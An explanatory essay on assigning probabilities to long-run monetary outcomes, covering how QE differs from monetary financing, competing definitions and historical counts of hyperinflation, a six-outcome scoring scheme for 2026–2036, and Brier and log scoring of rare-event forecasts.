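# Forecasting the long-run outcome of monetary policy: the odds of hyperinflation, asset inflation and slow currency erosion

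## How money, deficits and interest rates bear on prices

Monetary policy is the way a central bank manages a country's money and interest rates. Forecasting its long-run outcome means assigning probabilities to what prices will do over the next five, ten or twenty years. The question is most pressing where a government borrows heavily and the central bank buys much of the debt with newly created money, as the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have done at intervals since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. People who agree on those facts disagree about where they lead. Some expect the currency to collapse, while others expect share and house prices to climb for years, money to lose its value slowly, or inflation to return to the central bank's target.

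### Prices, inflation and real values

The price level is the average price of the things people buy. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks it with the consumer price index. Its staff collect prices in 75 urban areas, from about 22,000 shops and service businesses and 6,000 housing units, and weight each item by its share of household spending. They compare the cost of this basket with its cost in 1982–84, which they set at 100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put the index for October 2026 at 337.511, so a basket that cost $100 in 1982–84 now costs about $337.50.

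Inflation is a rise in that level. Economists usually state it as a percentage over a year because a one-point rise is a smaller proportional change when the index is higher. A rise of 9 points from 112.5 and a rise of 18 points from 225 are both 8 percent inflation. EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) reported the latest yearly figure for the United States, which is 3.7 percent for September 2026. October has no yearly figure because a lapse in government funding stopped the bureau from collecting prices in October 2025.

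Inflation measures how fast prices rise, so when it falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, prices keep rising, only more slowly, and the earlier increases remain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026), US consumer prices rose by about 4.1 percent a year over that period. At 2 percent a year, the same total increase would have taken about ten years. Even if inflation returned to 2 percent tomorrow, prices would stay higher than if it had been 2 percent throughout.

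A nominal value is a sum in plain dollars, and a real value is what the sum buys. Someone who put $10,000 in a drawer in October 2021 still had $10,000 in nominal terms five years later, but it bought only what about $8,200 had bought at the start. A worker whose pay rose 22 percent over the same years broke even. A savings account that pays 4 percent while prices rise 3.7 percent earns a real return of roughly 0.3 percent. A government that owes a fixed number of dollars owes less in real terms after every year of inflation, and its lenders bear the loss.

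### What a central bank does

A central bank issues banknotes and reserves, which are the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank and use to pay one another. Together they make up base money. Households cannot hold reserves, and most of the money they use is bank deposits, which commercial banks create when they make loans, as McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) explained in the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin*. The amount banks lend is not a fixed multiple of their reserves. In normal times the central bank steers the quantity of money indirectly, by changing the cost of borrowing.

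A central bank influences prices through a short-term policy rate. Higher rates make loans more expensive and saving more attractive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. In the United States the policy rate is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend reserves to each other overnight. In September 2026 the Fed raised its target range by a quarter point to 3¾ to 4 percent. Kevin Warsh (2026) said in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* that the aim was to return inflation to the Fed's 2 percent goal sooner. That goal is for the price index of personal consumption expenditures, which he estimated had risen around 3.6 percent in the year to August. In October the Fed left the range unchanged. Inflation had by then been above the goal for close to six years, though Warsh described inflation expectations as anchored, meaning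 that people still expect inflation to return to about 2 percent in the long run.

Before 2008 central banks kept reserves scarce and moved short-term interest rates by adding or removing small amounts. Reserves are now so plentiful that this no longer works, and central banks pay interest on them instead. A bank that can earn a safe return at the central bank has little reason to lend for less, so other short-term rates move with the rate on reserves. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) kept that rate at 3.65 percent, within its target range of 3½ to 3¾ percent.

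Reserves became plentiful because of quantitative easing, or QE. After the financial crisis, policy rates were roughly zero and could go little lower, so central banks tried to push down long-term rates by buying long-term government bonds. A bond's payments are fixed, so a buyer who pays more for it earns a lower return. A bond that pays $3 a year returns 3 percent at a price of $100 and about 2.7 percent at $110. CORE Econ's *Who really signs the banknotes?*, a unit of a free economics textbook, describes how these purchases create reserves. When the central bank buys a bond from a pension fund, for example, the fund receives a deposit at its own bank, and that bank receives new reserves.

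When a central bank buys government bonds, it changes the form of the government's debt without eliminating it. In March 2021 the Bank of England's bond-buying facility stood at £794 billion, most of it government debt, and commercial banks held £790 billion in reserve accounts at the Bank. Since the British government owns the Bank, it had in effect swapped long-term debt to investors for short-term debt to banks. The reserves do not force banks to lend. According to CORE Econ, banks lend when they see a profitable loan, and otherwise the reserves earn interest in their accounts. A single bank can get rid of reserves by buying something, but another bank then holds them.

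### Buying bonds and paying the government's bills

Many people call QE "printing money". The Federal Reserve uses that phrase only for a central bank permanently financing the government's deficit by issuing large amounts of currency, which economists call monetary financing. For example, if a government wants to spend $50 billion more in a year than it collects, the central bank creates $50 billion to cover this deficit, and the government uses it to pay soldiers, pensioners and builders. Michael Salemi, in Econlib's entry on hyperinflation, treats the inflation that can follow as a form of tax, because the government gets goods and services while everyone's money loses value.

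Under QE, by contrast, the central bank buys existing bonds from investors, so the government receives nothing directly from the sale. Economics Observatory's *Quantitative easing and monetary financing* adds that the central bank can later sell the bonds or let them mature, which removes the new money. The Federal Reserve explains that US law allows it to buy government debt only in the open market, which it does mainly through a group of large dealers. It concludes that its purchases "are not a means of financing the federal deficit."

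Quantitative easing (QE) resembles buying bonds directly from the government, because a pension fund that sells an old bond to the central bank can use the money to buy a new one from the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Quantitative Easing and the Growth in the Federal Reserve's Balance Sheet* (2010) noted that open-market purchases affect the budget deficit much as direct purchases would, since the Fed's profits from the bonds reduce the deficit. Alex Cukierman (2020), in *Quantitative easing and helicopter money*, called the two policies "not so distant cousins" because both create base money to buy government debt, though QE is the weaker form because it need not go with any extra public spending. The promise to reverse the purchases is also less firm than it sounds, and some economists count QE as monetary financing if nobody expects the central bank to sell the bonds.

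Two further differences affect prices more directly. The first is the interest paid on the new reserves. According to a column on VoxEU, an economists' policy site, the government saves no funding cost if the central bank pays a market rate on them. It saves only if the central bank stops paying, and the banks then bear the cost like a tax. The second difference is that the central bank decides when and how much to buy under QE, while under monetary financing the government has a say and the central bank can no longer refuse. This last difference probably matters most to a forecaster, because a central bank that cannot refuse to buy debt will also struggle to raise interest rates when prices rise quickly.

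Some purchases have little to do with either policy. The New York Fed's *FAQs* (2026) describe purchases of short-term Treasury bills that serve only to keep enough reserves in the banking system. The Fed had paused them by its September meeting. A rise in the Fed's holdings is therefore weak evidence unless we know why the Fed bought the assets.

### One purchase, four outcomes

A hypothetical country has a GDP (the value of what it produces in a year) of $1,000 billion, and its government has sold $1,000 billion of bonds to investors. The central bank buys $200 billion of them, or 20 percent of GDP. Investors now hold $800 billion in bonds and $200 billion in new bank deposits. Their banks hold $200 billion in new reserves.

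Two observers can both describe the purchase correctly and still disagree about its effect on prices, because they expect the government, the central bank and the public to act differently afterwards. One sees $200 billion of new deposits and no more goods than before, and expects prices to jump. The other sees investors who have swapped bonds for deposits, are no richer apart from any gain on the bond price, and have no special reason to spend more.

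The interest bill shows why the government's part is in doubt. Suppose the bonds pay 3 percent and reserves pay 2 percent, so the central bank earns $6 billion a year and pays out $4 billion. If inflation rises and the central bank raises the rate on reserves to 5 percent, it pays out $10 billion and still earns $6 billion. The government, which owns the central bank, bears the $4 billion loss, equal to 0.4 percent of GDP. Britain has faced this problem on a large scale. Paul Tucker of the Harvard Kennedy School warned that £838 billion of QE, with reserves earning the full policy rate, would add to the strain on the public finances as rates rose. A government under such strain has a motive to pressure its central bank. If it succeeds, and its need for finance determines monetary policy instead of the inflation target, economists call the result fiscal dominance.

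Four outcomes can follow from the same $200 billion:

- Hyperinflation, with prices rising by half or more every month, would require the government to go on paying its bills with new money whatever happened to prices, until people refused to hold the currency.
- Persistent asset inflation would require investors to keep moving their money into shares and houses while interest rates stayed low, without a matching surge of spending in the shops.
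- Slow currency erosion, with inflation of 4 percent or more for about a decade, would require the central bank to keep interest rates too low for years, by misjudgment or under pressure, while the public went on using the currency.
- Inflation back near target would require the central bank to raise rates whenever spending outran what the economy could produce, and the government to put up with the cost.

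The three outcomes differ a good deal in how much has to go wrong. Hyperinflation requires a currency to stop working as money. According to CORE Econ's *The sky's the limit*, it would no longer store value, serve as the unit in which people quote prices, or work as a means of payment. Slow erosion requires only a central bank that acts too late or too cautiously year after year. The outcomes can also overlap, since house prices may rise much faster than consumer prices in a decade when consumer prices rise 4 percent a year.

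The CORE Econ textbook calls it "a hotly disputed question" whether such purchases cause inflation. It answers that a central bank with an inflation target will raise rates and stop the process. This holds only while the central bank is free to raise rates, and how long it will stay free can only be estimated as a probability.

### Putting numbers on the outcomes

Forecasts expressed in words are hard to check. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September record that investors "placed high odds" on a quarter-point rise at that meeting, and the rise happened. But an investor who meant 60 percent and one who meant 95 percent would both have been right, with no way to tell who was the better forecaster.

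Odds against an event express its probability as a ratio of the chances that it doesn't happen to the chances that it does. A probability of 1 percent means odds of 99 to 1 against, 20 percent means 4 to 1 against, and 50 percent means even odds. A probability needs a stated period, because two people who hold the same view can quote very different numbers for different periods. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 18 percent over twenty years if it stays the same and each year is independent of the last.

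A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 6 of 120 comparable countries (invented figures) then had a decade of high inflation, the base rate is 5 percent. The forecaster has to choose the comparable cases, which are called the reference class. "Every country that ever ran a large deficit" and "rich countries that borrow in their own currency" are both defensible classes for the United States, and they can give very different base rates. Much of the disagreement about hyperinflation is about which class to use, even when nobody says so.

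Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of fifty unrelated events, about five of them should occur. Whether or not hyperinflation occurs, that single result can't show whether a 1 percent forecast was right. Testing such forecasts takes many separate results, and no one lives long enough to collect a hundred from twenty-year forecasts for one country.

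A density forecast assigns probabilities across the whole range of possible results. For average inflation over the next ten years, it might give a 10 percent chance of a rate below 1 percent, a 60 percent chance of 1 to 3 percent, a 25 percent chance of 3 to 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance of anything higher. A forecaster who says only "about 2.5 percent" may have those probabilities in mind or may think 10 percent inflation quite possible, and readers can't tell which from the single figure.

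## Defining the outcomes so that a forecast can be scored

Nobody can score the forecast "the dollar will collapse" because it doesn't define collapse or set a date. It might mean that a dollar buys fewer euros, that it buys fewer groceries, or that Americans stop using it, and the forecaster can always say the collapse is still to come. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. A scorable question needs a data series, a threshold, a date and a rule for disputes.

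A forecast question about consumer prices might be "Will the US consumer price index (CPI) for October 2036, in its first release, be 499.6 or higher?" The index would reach 499.6 after ten years of 4 percent inflation from its October 2026 level of 337.511. Reviewers at Metaculus check that a question's headline makes no stronger or weaker claim than its detailed criteria. The headline "Will the dollar collapse?" would fail that check, because people can keep using a currency while prices rise 4 percent a year.

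The term "everything bubble" combines three claims: that many kinds of asset are expensive, that they cost more than they are worth, and that their prices will fall. No published series measures what an asset is worth, but a forecaster can ask whether share or house prices will rise faster than consumer prices and incomes by a stated amount, and separately whether those asset prices will then fall.

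Small details of wording can decide how a forecast is scored. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for reviewing questions, which covers whether a threshold means "at least 50 percent" or "more than 50 percent" and whether ten people with the same question and source would broadly agree on the outcome. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter by late 2021 because nobody had settled what "regularly sell" or "restaurant" meant.

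### When the data fail

Official data can also go missing, as the US price index for October 2025 did. To calculate November's index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics carried most September prices forward to October, and rents forward from April, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. Prices were generally rising, so this made inflation look lower than it was. The Bureau expected the rent figures to hold down yearly inflation until April 2026. This distortion could easily change the answer to a question about one year's inflation, but it would barely affect a ten-year average.

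The US Treasury needed a figure for the missing month because it sells bonds whose payments rise with the index. Its *Appendix B to Part 356* (2013) already had a rule for replacing a missing month, which raises the last published index by the average monthly increase of the previous twelve months. If September's index is C and the index a year earlier is B, October's is C × (C/B)^(1/12). *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* gives the result, 325.604, and states that the Treasury will keep it even if the true figure appears later. Using that number, the missing yearly rate for October 2026 is about 3.7 percent.

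A forecaster can borrow most of the Treasury's other rules too. The Treasury ignores later revisions to the index, and if statisticians rebase it, the Treasury keeps using the old base for as long as they publish figures on it. If the index ends or changes fundamentally, the Treasury picks a substitute and its decision is final. I would not copy that rule for a forecast about high inflation, since the government would be judging its own record. I would have the two sides name an outside arbiter in advance.

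### What counts as hyperinflation

Most economists follow Phillip Cagan, who in 1956 set the threshold for hyperinflation at price increases of 50 percent a month. Because monthly increases compound, a basket that costs $100 today would cost $150 after one month, $225 after two and about $12,975 after twelve, a rise of about 12,875 percent in a year.

Under Cagan's definition, a single month of inflation above 50 percent is enough to count as hyperinflation. An episode ends when monthly inflation drops below 50 percent and stays there for at least a year. The economists Steve Hanke and Nicholas Krus added two conditions when they compiled a world table of hyperinflations. Monthly inflation must stay above 50 percent for 30 consecutive days, and other researchers must be able to replicate the estimate (Hanke and Bushnell, 2016, *Venezuela Enters the Record Book*).

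To exclude one-off jumps in prices, Stanley Fischer, Ratna Sahay and Carlos Végh left out episodes shorter than two months (Saboin-García 2018, *The Modern Hyperinflation Cycle*). They counted 13 countries with hyperinflation between 1984 and 1996, but would have counted 25 with the short episodes included, so the choice of rule can nearly double a base rate. Saboin-García used a threshold of 500 percent a year, or about 16 percent a month. That threshold includes Indonesia in the 1960s, which is missing from Hanke and Krus's table.

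Accountants use a much lower threshold because they need to decide when a company's figures in local currency become misleading. Under the US standard, they must treat an economy as "highly inflationary" if prices have risen more than 100 percent over three years. Prices that double in three years rise by about 26 percent a year, or 1.9 percent a month. The Center for Audit Quality's *Monitoring Inflation in Certain Countries* (2025) listed 18 countries above this threshold, mostly using figures for the end of 2024. They included Laos, where prices had risen 17 percent in the latest year, and Zimbabwe, where they rose 687 percent in 2024. Zimbabwe's inflation averaged about 19 percent a month, well below Cagan's threshold.

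International accounting rules leave more to judgment, because the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 29 Financial Reporting in Hyperinflationary Economies* sets no fixed rate. It lists five signs of hyperinflation. One is inflation near or above 100 percent over three years, and others include people keeping their savings or quoting prices in a foreign currency. PwC's *Hyperinflationary economies as at June 2026* (2026) named nine countries under this standard. Its list differs from the American one partly because it is more recent.

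| Definition | Threshold | Same pace per month | Same pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagan | 50 percent in a month | 50 percent | 12,875 percent |
| Hanke and Krus | 50 percent a month for 30 consecutive days, replicable data | 50 percent | 12,875 percent |
| Saboin-García | 500 percent in a year | 16 percent | 500 percent |
| US accounting standard | Over 100 percent in three years | 1.9 percent | 26 percent |

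A headline about "hyperinflation" may refer to any of these, and a forecaster should give a far higher probability to inflation of at least 26 percent a year than to inflation of at least 12,875 percent.

The data can matter as much as the threshold. Venezuela's central bank had stopped publishing regular inflation figures, so Hanke and Bushnell estimated inflation from the black-market price of the dollar. They multiplied the monthly rise in that price by the small rise in US prices, which gave 55.3 percent for the month to November 3, 2016. Venezuela qualified as having hyperinflation on December 3, after 30 days above the threshold. Saboin-García dated the start of the hyperinflation to November 2017. A question about hyperinflation in Venezuela by the end of 2016 would therefore have resolved "yes" using Hanke and Bushnell's date and "no" using Saboin-García's.

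For the United States, the official monthly price index can settle the question as long as it is published. If publication stopped for several months, an arbiter could use the dollar's price in a stable foreign currency, adjusted for that currency's own inflation. This works tolerably only when inflation is extreme, because in ordinary years exchange rates move a good deal without a matching change in shop prices.

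### Six outcomes that do not overlap

The threshold for slow currency erosion is inflation of 4 percent a year for ten years. That raises prices by 48 percent, so money loses about 32 percent of its purchasing power. At 2 percent a year, it loses about 18 percent.

The outcomes overlap unless a forecaster decides which takes precedence. One month of 50 percent inflation, with stable prices before and after, averages 4.1 percent a year over a decade, so nearly every hyperinflation would also count as slow erosion. Share and house prices also soar in hyperinflation, because people rush to exchange money for things that may hold their value. Much of this increase is only nominal. A share index that rose 10,000 percent in a year while consumer prices rose 12,875 percent would have lost about 22 percent in real terms.

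Two outcomes can also occur in the same decade, one after the other. Suppose house prices boom for five years while consumer inflation is 2 percent, and consumer inflation then rises to 7 percent for the next five. Consumer inflation averages about 4.5 percent over the decade. Someone who predicted asset inflation and someone who predicted erosion could both claim to be right.

The scheme covers the ten years from October 2026 to October 2036. A forecaster checks first for hyperinflation, then calculates average consumer inflation, and looks at real asset prices only if that average is between 1 and 4 percent. Sorting on consumer prices first keeps the outcomes from overlapping.

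| Outcome | Consumer prices | CPI in October 2036 | Real asset prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflation | 50 percent or more in at least one month | Any | Any |
| Slow currency erosion | Average of 4 percent a year or more | 499.6 or higher | Any |
| Persistent asset inflation | Average of 1 to under 4 percent | 372.8 to under 499.6 | Pass the test |
| Moderate overshoot | Average of 3 to under 4 percent | 453.6 to under 499.6 | Fail the test |
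| Inflation near target | Average of 1 to under 3 percent | 372.8 to under 453.6 | Fail the test |
| Deflation or very low inflation | Average under 1 percent | Under 372.8 | Any |

Every possible decade falls into exactly one row, so the six probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The band around the target is wide partly because the index the Federal Reserve targets usually rises a little more slowly than the CPI.

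The scheme classifies some cases awkwardly. If prices doubled in three years and then rose 2 percent a year for seven, average inflation would be about 8.7 percent, and the decade would count as "slow" erosion. Decades of 3.9 percent and 4.0 percent inflation fall in different rows, although shoppers could not tell the difference. The scheme also leaves no record of an asset boom that is followed by erosion, so anyone who cares about asset prices needs a separate forecast for them as well.

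### A test for persistent asset inflation

Persistent asset inflation has no standard threshold like Cagan's for hyperinflation. One workable test uses two price series, the S&P 500 index of large US companies' shares and the Federal Housing Finance Agency's index of house prices. The test compares each series' average over the twelve months to October 2036 with its average over the twelve months to October 2026. Persistent asset inflation has occurred if either series has risen by at least half relative to consumer prices and by at least a quarter relative to after-tax income per person.

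Suppose consumer prices rise 28 percent over the decade and income per person rises 45 percent. Shares would have to rise 92 percent to pass the consumer-price part (1.5 × 1.28 = 1.92) and 81 percent to pass the income part (1.25 × 1.45 = 1.81), so a rise of 92 percent would pass both.

Nearly every number in this test is arbitrary. A 50 percent rise over ten years, relative to consumer prices, works out to about 4.1 percent a year, and a forecaster could defend 3 or 5 percent equally well. House prices normally move less than share prices, so they are less likely to reach the same threshold. Accepting either series makes a pass more likely than requiring both. The test also leaves out gold, farmland and dividends. Averaging over twelve months reduces the effect of a crash or spike in the final weeks, but a ten-year boom that ends in a crash in 2035 could still fail the test.

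The test also can't identify the cause. Share prices may double because companies earn twice as much, with no help from the central bank. Someone who says loose money caused a boom has to argue for that cause separately.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Suppose one forecaster gives hyperinflation a 1 percent chance over the decade and another gives it 10 percent. Each forecaster's Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if hyperinflation happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

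| Forecast | Brier, no hyperinflation | Brier, hyperinflation | Log, no hyperinflation | Log, hyperinflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 10 percent | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

Under either score, the 1 percent forecaster does slightly better if hyperinflation does not happen, and the 10 percent forecaster does better by a much larger margin if it does. The 10 percent forecaster's advantage from one hyperinflation offsets the disadvantage from about 17 decades without one under the Brier score, and about 24 under the log score. Over many cases, the 10 percent forecast would score better only if the true probability were above 5.5 percent under the Brier score, or above about 4 percent under the log score.

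Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average only by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals q.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, objects to a consequence of the same formula. When the true probability is 10 percent, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25 percent, because zero is 10 points away from the true probability and 25 is 15 points away. Jewson calls the zero forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens one time in ten. He prefers a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens.

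Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) are less critical of the Brier score in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. They argue that the choice of score depends on the use, and that the log score may suit cases where overconfidence could lead to deaths. For hyperinflation I would use the log score, because the difference between a 0.1 and a 1 percent chance matters to someone buying insurance but barely changes the Brier score. However, the log score can penalize false certainty that an event won't happen only after the event has happened. Jewson writes that the log score ranks a 25 percent forecast above a zero forecast in every sample, but this is wrong for a sample with no events, where the zero forecast scores perfectly. Ten trials with a 10 percent chance each produce no event about 35 percent of the time.

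### Telling 1 percent from 3 percent

Suppose one forecaster gives the United States a 1 percent chance of hyperinflation over the decade and a second gives it 3 percent. If no hyperinflation occurs, a reader who trusted both equally should now favor the first by about 50.5 to 49.5, because the first gave that result a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 97 percent. If hyperinflation occurs, the odds move to 3 to 1 in favor of the second, which is still far from proof. Even two centuries of data would not settle which forecaster is right, because twenty decades would pass without hyperinflation 82 percent of the time at a 1 percent risk per decade and 54 percent of the time at 3 percent.

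Scoring the forecasts on more countries makes it easier to identify the better forecaster. If the two forecasters apply their probabilities to 100 similar countries for one decade, the first expects one hyperinflation and the second expects three. The log score favors the higher forecast if at least two occur. It therefore favors the wrong forecaster about 26 percent of the time if the true risk is 1 percent, and about 19 percent of the time if it is 3 percent. With 500 countries observed for one decade, or 100 countries observed for five, these error rates fall to about 3 and 7 percent, respectively.

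Serafini and colleagues showed that when events are rarer still, even 10,000 observations may not settle which of two forecasts is better. They compared an earthquake probability of 0.1 percent with one a third as large across 10,000 cells, each a combination of place, time and magnitude. They preferred one forecast only if the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. That required more than 12 earthquakes to favor the higher forecast, or fewer than 2 to favor the lower. The higher forecast implied 10 earthquakes and the lower about 3, and either count would have left the comparison undecided.

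These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but hyperinflations often are not. Of the 57 episodes in Hanke and Krus's updated table, 14 began in January 1992 in former Soviet republics, most of which still used the Russian ruble. Treating them as 14 separate tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Forecasters would also give Switzerland and Venezuela different probabilities. Both scores allow for this because they penalize each country's forecast separately and then average the penalties. That average measures how well a forecaster's method works across countries, so it supports the US forecast only if the forecaster used the same method to make it.

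## How often hyperinflation has happened

Most counts of hyperinflation start from the table in Hanke and Krus's *World Hyperinflations* (2012), which lists 56 episodes, from revolutionary France in 1795 to Zimbabwe in 2007–08. According to Hanke and Bushnell, researchers had scattered their results across many publications and measured inflation in different ways, so Hanke and Krus spent about two years gathering original price data and recalculating the rates.

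The episodes differ enormously in severity. Hungarian prices doubled every 15 hours in July 1946, while Taiwan's wholesale prices rose 50.8 percent in February 1947 and barely qualified as hyperinflation. The median episode lasted 11 months, and the longest, in Nicaragua, lasted 58.

The quality of the data varies too. The peak rate comes from consumer prices for 42 of the 56 episodes, wholesale prices for 10 and exchange rates for 4. For the last months of Zimbabwe's hyperinflation, Hanke and Krus, in *The Hyperinflation Table*, calculated an exchange rate from the share prices of one company, Old Mutual, in Harare and London. Many of the post-Soviet figures come from government sources that the World Bank had not reviewed. Hanke and Krus believed that North Korea had hyperinflation around 2010 but left it out because the only reliable prices were for rice.

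### How 56 episodes became 71

The economics blog Conversable Economist reported that the table had 58 entries by January 2019. The new ones were Venezuela and a second episode in Zimbabwe, which *Zimbabwe hyperinflates, again* (Hanke and Bostrom, 2025) describes. Later papers added episodes in German-occupied Poland and in Suriname, and *A Note on the Lódz Ghetto Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Blustein, 2025) brought the total to 67. *On Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Saade, 2025) then raised it to 71 by adding two episodes in Zambia in the 1980s, one in Africa's CFA franc zone in 1994 and one in Belarus in 2011.

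At least ten of the fifteen additions were old episodes that researchers had missed. The count is therefore probably still too low, mainly for poor or occupied places where few price records survive. Researchers are very unlikely to have missed a hyperinflation in a rich country such as postwar Canada, so further work will tend to raise the base rate for the world without changing the rate for rich countries.

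Some of the additions are weak cases. One is the CFA franc, the currency of thirteen African states, which had a fixed exchange rate with the French franc. *Devaluation of the CFA Franc in Senegal* (2008) describes how the price of one French franc rose from 50 CFA francs to 100 on January 12, 1994, doubling the local cost of imports. Hanke and Saade estimate inflation from exchange rates, and their peak of about 101 percent a month almost exactly matches that 100 percent rise. Shop prices would have doubled only if every price had moved with the exchange rate. If other prices had stayed the same, a household that spent 30 percent of its budget on imports would have paid 30 percent more overall, well below Cagan's threshold.

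The CFA zone is also an odd member of the list because *Preserving the CFA Zone* describes its earlier inflation as substantially lower than in most developing countries. Mises Wire's *New Entries in the History of Hyperinflation* welcomes the longer table but calls the CFA case a one-off and warns against treating the new entries as typical. Belarus peaked at about 52.4 percent a month, so it would drop off the list if that figure were three percentage points too high.

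The table also counts shared currencies inconsistently. The CFA franc zone is one entry, but the former Soviet republics have 14 entries that begin in January 1992, when most still shared the ruble. Counting both by currency would reduce the total to about 58, and counting both by country would raise it to about 83. A few entries, such as the Lódz Ghetto and the Free City of Danzig, would not appear on an ordinary list of countries.

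The minimum duration required changes the count even more. Of the original 56 episodes, 13 lasted one month and 9 lasted two, so a rule requiring more than two months leaves 34. It would exclude nine of the 14 episodes that began in January 1992. CORE Econ uses this rule and counts 18 cases in 16 countries between 1985 and 2024.

The longer list fits a question that resolves "yes" after a single month of inflation above 50 percent. But many of the short episodes were sudden price adjustments that happened when a government lifted price controls or gave up a fixed exchange rate. The United States has neither economy-wide price controls nor a fixed exchange rate, so the shorter list is probably a better guide to its risk.

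### Most episodes came in clusters

Sorting the original 56 episodes by starting date shows how unevenly they fall.

| Start of episode | Episodes | Lasting more than two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1795 | 1 | 1 |
| 1920–23 | 7 | 6 |
| 1941–48 | 8 | 6 |
| 1949–83 | 1 | 0 |
| 1984–90 | 8 | 6 |
| 1991–98 | 30 | 14 |
| 1999–2012 | 1 | 1 |

No hyperinflation occurred in the nineteenth century, according to Conversable Economist's *A Systematic List of Hyperinflations* (2012). Fifteen episodes occurred during the two world wars or in their aftermath. The largest group came in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Latin America has a long history of inflation but had only seven of the 56 episodes.

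CORE Econ counts no hyperinflations between 1947 and 1984. Hanke and Krus's dates do not quite support this, because China had hyperinflation from October 1947 to May 1949 and Bolivia's began in April 1984. Between those two episodes, their original table lists only one month of hyperinflation, in Chile in 1973. Taiwan's last episode ended in the same month as China's. A forecaster in 1983 who looked back over the previous thirty years could easily have concluded that hyperinflation no longer happened.

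### When high inflation gets worse

Fischer, Sahay and Végh (2002) found in *Modern Hyper- and High Inflations* that almost 20 percent of market economies had been through a period of inflation above 100 percent a year since 1947. Few of these periods became hyperinflations. The paper also grouped country-years by inflation rate and recorded which group each country was in a year later. Saboin-García reproduces these results, which cover 3,857 country-years.

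| Inflation this year | Lower group next year | Same group | Higher group | Above 400 percent next year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 percent | – | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% | 3,343 |
| 25–50 percent | 46.5% | 38.4% | 15.1% | 0% | 279 |
| 50–100 percent | 33.6% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 2.5% | 122 |
| 100–200 percent | 40.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 200–400 percent | 35.3% | 17.6% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 17 |
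| Over 400 percent | 32.4% | 67.6% | – | 67.6% | 37 |

Inflation of up to 200 percent was more likely to fall into a lower range than to rise into a higher one. But nearly half the countries with inflation above 200 percent passed 400 percent the next year. That figure comes from only 17 country-years, so the true chance could easily be a quarter or two thirds.

Applying these yearly chances ten times in a row gives a country that starts below 25 percent inflation about a 1.2 percent chance of passing 400 percent at some point in the decade. The chance is about 5 percent for a country that starts between 25 and 50 percent, and about 15 percent for one that starts between 50 and 100 percent. The calculation assumes that next year's inflation depends only on this year's, and not on anything else about the country.

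The 1.2 percent is probably too high for the United States, where inflation is 3.7 percent, because the lowest group also includes inflation of 24 percent. Inflation of 400 percent a year is also only about 14 percent a month, far below Cagan's threshold, although yearly figures can miss a single extreme month.

Countries usually had some warning. Saboin-García found 19 cycles in which inflation reached 500 percent a year. In 13 of them, inflation had first been between 50 and 500 percent for one to fifteen years, with a median of six. The other six were in former Soviet republics, where inflation was already extreme when the available data begin. Inflation stayed above 500 percent for three to four years on average, longer than the typical episode in Hanke and Krus's table, partly because Saboin-García's threshold is lower.

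### From a count to a ten-year chance

A yearly base rate is the number of episodes divided by the number of country-years (one country observed for one year). We can count the countries using a list such as the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership Codebook V2024* (2024), which records when each state entered and left the international system. Assuming an average of about 155 states, the period from 1950 to 2024 had roughly 11,600 country-years. About 50 of the 71 hyperinflations began in that period, so the yearly rate, h, is 50/11,600, or 0.43 percent.

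If the annual risk of hyperinflation, h, is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is (1 − h)^10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − h)^10. With h at 0.43 percent, the ten-year risk is 4.2 percent. It is 1.5 percent if h is based on only the 18 longer episodes that CORE Econ counts.

War and state collapse explain many of these episodes. About 30 of the 50 occurred in the former Soviet republics in the 1990s, the Yugoslav wars, Zaire and its successor, Angola or Nicaragua. The remaining 20 or so include those in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Zimbabwe and Venezuela. Some classifications are debatable, since the 20 also include Peru, which was fighting an insurgency when its prices surged, and Poland, whose communist government was falling. If about 10,000 country-years were free of war and collapse, the rate is 0.2 percent a year, or 2 percent a decade.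 Counting only the eight or so episodes that clearly lasted more than two months gives 0.8 percent a decade.

| Reference class, 1950–2024 | Episodes | Country-years | Chance per year | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, any duration | about 50 | 11,600 | 0.43% | 4.2% |
| All countries, over two months | 18 | 11,600 | 0.16% | 1.5% |
| No war or collapse, any duration | about 20 | 10,000 | 0.20% | 2.0% |
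| No war or collapse, over two months | about 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

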